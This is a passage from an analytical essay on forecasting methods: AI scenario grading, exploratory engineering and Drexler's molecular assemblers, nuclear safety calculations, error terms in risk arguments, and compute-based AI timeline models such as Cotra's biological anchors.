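The overall figure combines very different results. The bug-fixing score started at 72% and rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount, while revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The figure also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories of prediction, which gives between 58% and 66%, but the mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The result for a single measure can also depend on which forecast it is compared with. METR's coding time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at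 only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

At 65% of the predicted pace, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. Soon afterward, however, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

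The authors graded themselves, which matters most for the qualitative predictions, where they had to decide what counted as a hit. A bigger limitation is that the 2025 chapters mostly extend trends that readers could already see. The stolen AI, the race between governments and the loss of control all come later in the story. The 75% score on the first part is evidence about the speed of AI progress, but it is very weak evidence about how governments will behave.

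Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, can be checked against a longer stretch of events. Published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, it described the next five years of AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that it got many things wrong, but say it correctly anticipated training runs costing $100 million, broad American controls on chip exports, and AI systems that reason in written steps and use more computation while answering. Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the earlier scenario reads like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years."

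This is better evidence than the grading of *AI 2027*, because few people expected those developments in 2021. Still, it is one scenario, and people remember it because it did well. Judging the method fairly would require a list of AI scenarios from around 2021, including the forgotten ones, and a count of how many did as well.

### Fiction as a guide to policy

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Amy Nelson (2020) warn against treating invented futures as predictions. They argue that vivid detail makes scenarios seem likelier than they are, that planners become anchored to one story, and that fear makes people ignore probabilities. Their strongest example comes from the Cold War. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, a research organization that advised the US military, assumed a surprise attack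 on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the military to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which raised the risk of an accidental war.

Scenarios can reveal real weaknesses even if the events they describe never happen. In 2001, an exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack and exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities. Estimating probabilities also has dangers. Before September 11, 2001, American agencies failed to act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons because they thought the plot highly unlikely.

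Montgomery and Nelson's proposed safeguard is less convincing for AI. They want scenarios to change as little as possible about the world and to avoid "heroic assumptions," such as machine learning methods that don't yet exist. That rule would exclude many implausible scenarios, but it would also favor forecasts of little change, and forecasters have underestimated AI year after year. If applied strictly in 2021, it would probably have ruled out some of Kokotajlo's successful predictions.

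The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defends concrete scenarios as a test for proposals. Anyone who says that America should win the AI race has to write down what it would do with its lead. Anyone who proposes retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation, has to name jobs that human-level AI couldn't also take. The group found a gap in its own work this way. A draft had the United States and China agreeing to pause AI development, but much of the technology for checking that each side complied didn't exist, so the writers went back and added a crash program to develop it. (That was for a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe as a proposal and not a prediction, so it would be a mistake to grade it as a forecast.)

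The AI Futures Project accepts much of the criticism. It names the simulation heuristic as a risk for its own writers and calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest danger. It also points out that a story can't easily include a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI." It responds by writing several scenarios and favoring policies that would work in many of them.

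The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates five scenarios that British officials first built in 2023. The officials started with five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The report deliberately gives no probabilities. This avoids false precision, but as Montgomery and Nelson point out, it doesn't stop readers from treating some futures as more likely than others. A reader might assume that "Take-Off" has a 20% chance because it is one of five scenarios, although the experts chose the set for variety.

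### From a possible path to a probable one

Writing a scenario can show whether a set of assumptions fits together. In one draft they did not, because the verification technology was missing. A scenario can also rebut the claim that an outcome could never happen by describing one workable route to it, even if that route has only a 1% chance. Tversky and Kahneman accept scenarios for showing that an outcome is feasible, but warn against using them as the main tool for estimating its probability.

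A scenario can also identify early signs to watch for, and seeing one should change the probability people give the scenario. The less likely the sign would be if the scenario were wrong, the more it should raise that probability. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025. Suppose this had a 90% chance if the scenario was on track and an 80% chance if progress was going to be much slower. Seeing the advertisements then multiplies the odds in favor of the scenario by only 1.1. A sign with chances of 90% and 30% would multiply the odds by three, and it would take about ten independent signs of the weaker kind to match it. The starting odds have to come from another source, such as a reference class or a panel of forecasters.

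## Calculating a technology from physical law before it exists

A written scenario can show that an outcome is feasible only if readers accept every step. When the steps are physical, such as whether a bearing turns or a reaction spreads, an engineer can calculate them. The calculation needs no past cases, so it can cover a device unlike anything on record. It takes the form of a short argument:

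1. Physicists know the laws that govern the device.
2. A model of the design obeys those laws and includes everything that affects whether the device works.
3. The device works in the model.
4. Therefore the device is possible.

The laws of ordinary matter have passed a huge number of tests, and other people can check the arithmetic. The model is the weak point, because the laws don't specify which processes matter in a particular device.

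"Possible" here means only that the finished device would work. To conclude that someone will build it, a forecaster also needs reason to believe that it can be reached from today's tools, that people will pay for each stage, and that no cheaper technology will do the job first. Predicting a date requires estimating how long each stage will take. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903, and the first satellite flew 54 years later. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later. The physics was sound in both cases, but forecasters could not have used it to predict the difference in timing.

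The missing premise could be the first of two laws in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, that technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law." If that is true, whatever is possible and useful will eventually exist, though the law doesn't predict when. But the law is a generalization about the history of technology, so a forecaster who uses it is again relying on past cases.

### Exploratory engineering

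K. Eric Drexler made the most ambitious argument of this kind. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecular assemblers, machines that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly the right positions. *Nanosystems* (1992) supplied the calculations. Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering: designing and analyzing devices that nobody yet has the tools to make. An exploratory engineer looks for a design that is easy to analyze rather than the best one, and leaves wide safety margins so that moderate errors don't change the answer. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of his 2013 lecture, *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology*, such methods can answer a "limited yet illuminating" range of questions.

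Some of the calculations are simple. A moving part that is a million times smaller but travels at the same speed finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time, so a factory made of such parts could process a million times as much material for its weight. In a review of the idea, Open Philanthropy lists the capabilities Drexler calculated, including systems that double the capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

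According to *Looking Forward*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, scientific knowledge that was already forty years old would have been enough to analyze this technology, though not to build it. If so, a correct analysis could have existed for decades without bringing the machines any closer. In the RAND report *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, Nelson and Shipbaugh doubted that a detailed analysis could yet produce a fully credible road map for such an immature field.

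Scaling arguments also assume that the parts exist. Making them depends on chemistry, and that became the main point of dispute.

### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, believed that assemblers were physically impossible. He argued that to control all the atoms in a reaction, an assembler would need more "fingers" than would fit in the space (the fat fingers problem). Atoms would also stick to the fingers instead of coming off where they should (the sticky fingers problem). *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters between the two men.

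Drexler replied that assemblers would position whole molecules, as enzymes do, rather than single atoms. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbors, so they need no fingers to hold them. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said the machines would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring molecules together in a chosen place and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He calculated that, with suitable molecules, such reactions could run a million times a second as reliably as a computer's switches.

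Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one, and that the list of reactions that work reliably might be "a very, very short list." This objection challenges Drexler's model because it implies that he left out the competing reactions. The argument about water was weaker. In a 2004 letter quoted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of no scientist who would endorse it, even among those who agreed with Smalley's conclusion.

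The two men also had different burdens of proof, because Drexler needed only one sufficient set of reactions, while Smalley had to rule out every possible set. Neither could settle the matter without working through particular reactions.

### From simulation to experiment

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led an effort to calculate from physical law how diamond could be built with molecular tools. A tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms would press against a diamond surface, then pull away and leave the pair behind. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal, a computational physicist, reviews one of the team's papers. Bonding the carbon to the surface was easy. Removing the tool took about 5 electron volts, which a mechanical pull can supply, but pulling the carbon off again took less energy than leaving it there. In the simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed four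 times out of five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time. The tools would also have stuck to one another.

In a larger simulation, described in Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the germanium tool worked at both room temperature and 80 kelvin. The simulation took over 100,000 hours of processor time. A later paper claimed that the tool always ended up in the higher-energy state, which titotal thought strange. A commenter suggested that the earlier calculation had neglected the energy of vibrating atoms. If so, including that energy changed the result from failure to success.

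Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticized Drexler's proposals, agreed to test the idea experimentally but gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image that researchers couldn't tell whether an operation had worked, a problem that no simulation of the tool would have revealed. Freitas and Merkle's project had planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. In 2023, titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever came.

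Part of that pessimism is now out of date. The company CBN Nano Technologies has carried out such reactions on silicon, in work whose coauthors include Freitas and Merkle. A scanning tunneling microscope normally images a surface with a sharp metal tip. The company reversed the arrangement, so that tall molecules standing on one surface act as both tip and tool and build on a flat piece of silicon above them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes removing single hydrogen atoms this way. The removal succeeded in 27 of 28 trials, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter sympathetic to Drexler.

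Adding atoms was the harder test. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed carbon pairs at chosen sites at 4 kelvin and then extended them into four-atom chains.

| Result of the step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| One carbon pair in place | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| A second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
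| One pair extended to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| The other pair extended too | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These results answer the sticky fingers objection for at least one reaction. They also show how little a simple calculation can reveal. For the transfer to work, the tool's bond to the carbon must break as the tool pulls away, rather than the carbon's new bond to the silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.200 and 5.139 electron volts respectively, so the bond that has to break is about 1% stronger. From those two numbers, a chemist would have guessed that the transfer fails about as often as it works, but a simulation of the whole motion led to a successful transfer.

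Smalley's point about the wrong reaction still partly holds. On bare silicon, the company's first tool sometimes deposited carbon and sometimes removed a silicon atom, and *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) explores both outcomes. According to Biostasis, a redesigned tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. So chemists can control which reaction happens, but they have to work out how for each one.

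Multiplying the four yields gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without an error. A factory would need far better yields. Unless the machine could find and repair its mistakes, fewer than about seven steps in ten million could fail if a million-step structure were to have an even chance of being perfect.

### How much computation can settle

titotal also argues that better theory won't make experiments unnecessary, because the equations are too hard to solve exactly. A unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. If each electron can be at any of ten points along each of three directions, it has 1,000 possible positions, and the full description needs

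$$1{,}000^{28} = 10^{84}$$

numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. One fast method that takes a minute for 100 electrons would take about two years for 10,000, and it often gets a basic electrical property, the band gap, wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method would take about 19,000 years for 10,000 electrons, and its answer for diamond is still 8% off.

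People often reply that AlphaFold, an AI system, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from data without solving the underlying equations. Its success is a good reason not to treat the limits of today's methods as permanent, but it depended on the many protein structures biologists had already measured. A better reply is that exploratory engineers don't have to predict every material, because they can choose ones that are easy to calculate and add a safety margin. The limit matters much more to someone who needs a complicated device to work on the first attempt.

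titotal was responding to a scenario in which Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligent AI killing everyone with microscopic diamond-like machines. Some commenters objected that this was only one example of what such an AI might do, so refuting it changes little. Another answered that people choose their clearest examples, so the failure of one should lower confidence at least slightly. The second view is more reasonable, though any adjustment should be small, since titotal's evidence was about the pace of human research and didn't show that the machines are impossible.

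### Two nuclear calculations

Unlike Drexler, who wanted to prove that something could happen, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller tried in 1946 to prove that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. The fear was that the bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to fuse the nuclei around them, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Their report for Los Alamos National Laboratory compares the energy that fusion adds to hot air with the energy that the air's electrons radiate away. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss.

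Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists chose values that overstated the danger wherever they were unsure. They gave each nucleus an effective target area of 2 barns, although the largest area measured for other particles reacting with nitrogen was about an eighth of a barn. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

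The margin of safety, the ratio of energy losses to gains, shrank as the temperature rose toward 10 million electron volts, or more than 100 billion degrees. The report calls this disquieting. But heating enough air, more than 1,000 cubic meters, to that temperature would have taken a bomb far larger than any then planned. In such a large volume, collisions between electrons and light would also drain more energy.

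Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left the question open. They saw a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might cause worldwide radioactive contamination. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. But in a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314 on Physics Forums, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, said that Konopinski's work had put the question "really at rest."

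Pessimistic numbers protect against a wrong value for a process in the model, but not against a process that is missing from it. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the bomb's designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They had neglected the reactions of lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, and those reactions turned out to contribute most of the energy. The designers made this error even though they understood the relevant theory and knew that the stakes were high. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

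The same calculation had correctly shown that the bomb would explode. Extra energy couldn't change that conclusion, but it made the yield forecast wrong, and it would have been disastrous for anyone relying on 8 megatons as a maximum. Calculation is most reliable for showing that a technology is possible, because one working design is enough and the designer can leave room for surprises. It is also reliable for setting limits when it uses a law that covers every process, such as the conservation of energy.

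A limit that depends on a list of processes is only as good as the list. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The calculation left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered, and the true age is about 4.5 billion years. (Models of AI progress can leave out important mechanisms too.)

### The chance that the argument is wrong

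Ord and colleagues show how to include this kind of error in a probability. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about its risk is sound. If X happens, then A is either true or false, so

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

Multiplying conditional probabilities, as with the stages of a scenario, turns this into

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

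A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

That is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The reported number matters less as it becomes more extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

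A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish between errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Kelvin's theory was incomplete, Castle Bravo's model was too narrow, and NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Small risks of error also add up, so an argument with 30 steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

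The main objection is that nobody knows P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest term to estimate. In the example, it determines almost the whole answer:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| One in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| One in a thousand | About 1 in a million |
| One in ten | About 1 in 10,000 |

A flaw in a safety argument also doesn't mean that the danger is real. Another accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, ran for five years based on an argument that put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, their upper limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion.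 A forecaster should therefore estimate P(X | not A) from the remaining evidence, as if the argument had never existed.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a similar complaint about AI risk by arguing that rough probabilities are unavoidable when someone must choose between options that include doing nothing. Ord and colleagues also work backward from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, with 6.5 billion people at risk, the total probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. People can debate whether it is that low without agreeing on an exact figure.

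A second, independent argument helps more than making the first more precise. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, there is only a one in a million chance that both are. The 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, arguing that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if neither were true, dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

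The formula also applies to claims that a device will work. Suppose a calculation gives a design a 99.9% chance of working, but there is a 20% chance that the model left out something important. If it did, the design has only a 30% chance of working. The overall chance is then about 86%. The estimated chance of failure rises from one in a thousand to about one in seven. That would be unacceptable for a nuclear reactor, but the device is still probably possible.

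## Monte Carlo forecasts built on computing power

Several forecasters have tried to predict when transformative AI will be developed from the supply of computing power. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, project how much developers will be able to afford, and find the year when developers will first be able to afford enough. Because the inputs are uncertain, they can use Monte Carlo simulation.

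These forecasts measure progress in effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ operations, and its algorithms need only a third as many operations as those of 2020 to get the same result. Its effective compute, measured against 2020, is 3 × 10²⁵.

### A small model worked by hand

The simplest version has two inputs. The gap G is the number of powers of ten by which effective compute still has to grow, and r is the number of powers of ten it gains each year. The wait in years is

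$$T = \frac{G}{r}$$

Suppose G could be anything from 6 to 14 and r anything from 0.4 to 0.8 (growth of 2.5 to 6.3 times a year), with every value in each range equally likely. One run draws a value for each and does the division. Five runs might go like this:

| Run | Gap (powers of ten) | Gain per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.50 | 18.4 years |
| 2 | 12.6 | 0.70 | 18.0 years |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.56 | 12.5 years |
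| 4 | 13.5 | 0.45 | 30.0 years |
| 5 | 10.4 | 0.65 | 16.0 years |

The median of these five is 18 years. With many thousands of runs it settles at 16.7, and 80% of the results fall between 10.8 and 25 years. If a fraction p of N runs gives some result, the standard error of that fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

so 10,000 runs pin down a 10% result to within about 0.3 percentage points. That is only the error from random sampling.

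The ends of the two ranges limit the wait in every run to between 7.5 years (6/0.8) and 35 years (14/0.4). The output therefore rules out a date within seven years, although nobody has argued against one. Growth is also constant within each run, so no run includes a war that stops chip production or AI systems that speed up research.

Drawing the two inputs separately assumes that they are unrelated, which is doubtful. If AGI needs relatively little computation, AI systems will become useful sooner and bring in money for more chips, so small gaps would tend to go with fast growth. But developers might respond to a hard problem by spending more, so that large gaps would go with fast growth. The next table shows the results if the two inputs are perfectly correlated in either direction.

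| Relation between the inputs | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps go with fast growth | 8.9 years | 16.7 years | 30.0 years |
| Independent | 10.8 years | 16.7 years | 25.0 years |
| Large gaps go with fast growth | 15.5 years | 16.7 years | 17.4 years |

Correlation between the inputs doesn't change the median wait, but it changes the tails a lot, so a forecaster who looks only at the median will miss its effect. With independent inputs, the chance of a wait under nine years is 2.5%, and the chance of one over 30 years is 2%. If small gaps go with fast growth, both chances rise to about 10%.

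Parts of the growth rate may also be linked, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 algorithmic innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation used to develop each. Among innovations that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. But Barnett's analysis suggests that capping computing power would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so the link may be fairly weak.

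### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI). The condition is

$$\text{spending} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic gain} \ge \text{operations needed with 2020 algorithms}$$

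Nobody knew the right-hand side, so Cotra took six guesses from biology, the "anchors," and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
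| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI. In that case, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, so the model's probability of it arriving by 2100 could never exceed 90%.

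For the three anchors based on a brain-sized network, the number of operations is

$$F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶, ten times the figure for the brain. H is the horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether an action worked. The last term is the number of such episodes needed to train a model with P parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). K and α come from results with smaller networks. Lengthening the horizon from a minute to a day multiplies the result by 1,440, and Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty.

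Cotra also cut the distribution at the low end. DeepMind had used about 10²³ operations to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore gave no probability to amounts below that level and reduced the probability of amounts from there up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the distribution for the lifetime anchor and 10% for the short-horizon anchor.

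The other inputs were projections. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, enough for 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, around 2042, and grow with that economy at 3% a year. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. By 2050 a developer could spend about $510 billion and get 1,000 times as much computation per dollar as in 2025, for a total of 2 × 10³² operations. Better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹, the lowest level Cotra allowed for it. On these figures, a developer could first afford that anchor's median requirement around 2044.

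*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that, across all the anchors, the model gave about an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Cotra's median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022. When she first shared the work, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the specific numbers were "very much in flux."

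### Adding automation

In Davidson's 2023 model, unlike Cotra's, spending and algorithmic progress depend on what AI can do. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Davidson's central estimate was that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew by a steady 3.6 times a year, going from 20% to all tasks would take about seven years. Davidson expected it to take about three, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten.

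Davidson acknowledged that leaving out companies' incentives to invest was a significant weakness of the model. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, includes them. It combines a similar account of computing and automation with a model of the whole economy, in which investors decide how much to put into AI by weighing future returns against consumption today. GATE therefore calculates investment within the model, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely real investors match the idealized ones.

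### What happened to the inputs

AGI had not arrived by late 2026, so nobody can score the forecast dates yet, but several of their inputs can be measured. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data on recent trends. Scott Alexander used that comparison to review Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, the expected rate compounds to a factor of about 600 and the actual rate to about 140,000.

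The 10.7 is the product of 3.6 for physical computation and 3.0 for algorithms. The repeated 3.6 may be a coincidence or a mistake, because Crox put the original rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5 and the measured rate at about 12. Either pair of numbers leads to the same conclusion. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual improvement was 200%. If Alexander's 3.6 is right, the error about algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in powers of ten. Most of the rest came from training runs getting longer, which neither model included.

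Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress toward transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimize a system that doesn't exist yet, and chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years. But later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the possible savings already made, while the most advanced language models still had much room to improve.

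Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Those numbers account for only part of the change in date, because Crox also lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

| Changes to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

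Crox's overall figure of 2030 is the mean across a range of scenarios. The lower requirement came from a guess, which may be reasonable, that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Measured data alone moved the date by about six years.

When Alexander wrote in February 2026, forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the median date forecast at that time. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. The claim that transformative AI would probably arrive this century still looks sound, but the model gave far too little probability to early dates.

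### The critics and the outcome

Yudkowsky made the most sweeping criticism, that the amount of computation used by evolution or a brain had no bearing on how much AI researchers would need. In Astral Codex Ten's paraphrase, he argued that people had tried biological estimates before and none had ever worked, and that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another one that put AGI 30 years away.

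The evolution anchor is the easiest to criticize. Its estimate of the computation in all animal brains counts only nematodes, a group of tiny worms, and treats the contribution of other animals as negligible. Cotra had evidence that this anchor was too high, because AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. But the evolution anchor didn't cause the error in the forecast. The three anchors that require the least computation have a combined weight of 35%, so the median of the whole distribution falls about halfway through the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander found that keeping only that anchor hardly changes the result.

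One reply to Alexander is that nobody should be reassured because the extremes cancel out. If an economist's growth forecast included the Second Coming at one extreme and generous aliens at the other, a prime minister would not trust the middle of the range. This is a fair reason to doubt the medium-horizon anchor, but it doesn't show whether the anchor is too high or too low.

Yudkowsky also expected a paradigm change that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent. Alexander sees no such change so far. The nearest candidate is the discovery around 2024 that models do much better when they compute for longer before answering. One critic argues that this is the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Earlier versions of GPT had each used about 100 times the training computation of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Cotra's model has no term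 for computation used while answering, so the critic is right that it left out something important. Even so, the measured growth in training inputs can explain most of the error without a new paradigm.

Yudkowsky's broader prediction was that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better. So far the first possibility looks right. But he gave no more specific date, so his prediction was easier to satisfy than Cotra's.

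The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the whole model depended on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, but that part of the forecast held up well. Nostalgebraist also noted, almost as an aside, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two inputs, and that Cotra had based the input for algorithmic progress mainly on a single study. This turned out to be the most important criticism. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent the least time on that part.

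Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Hobbhahn also argued that the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for key inputs such as chip prices and algorithmic progress. Ranges would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because the published evidence Cotra cited implied that the computing power needed for a given result halved every 13 to 36 months, an improvement of 1.3 to 1.9 times a year. To include the actual rate of three times a year, Cotra's range would have had to allow for faster progress than any study had measured.

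### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. The simplest version changes one input at a time. A more thorough one changes several together, because some inputs matter only in combination.

Cotra's model shows why this matters. Astral Codex Ten describes how Yudkowsky, in an imagined dialogue, has Open Philanthropy reply that the model already includes algorithmic progress and isn't very sensitive to it. That reply was more or less correct, because Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve in total, by a factor of 100 to 100,000 depending on the anchor. For the medium-horizon anchor the limit was 1,000. Using the projections above for spending and prices, the median requirement for that anchor becomes affordable in these years:

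| Algorithmic progress | Total gain limited to 1,000 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every two years | 2044 | 2042 |
| Requirement falls by two-thirds every year | 2044 | 2032 |

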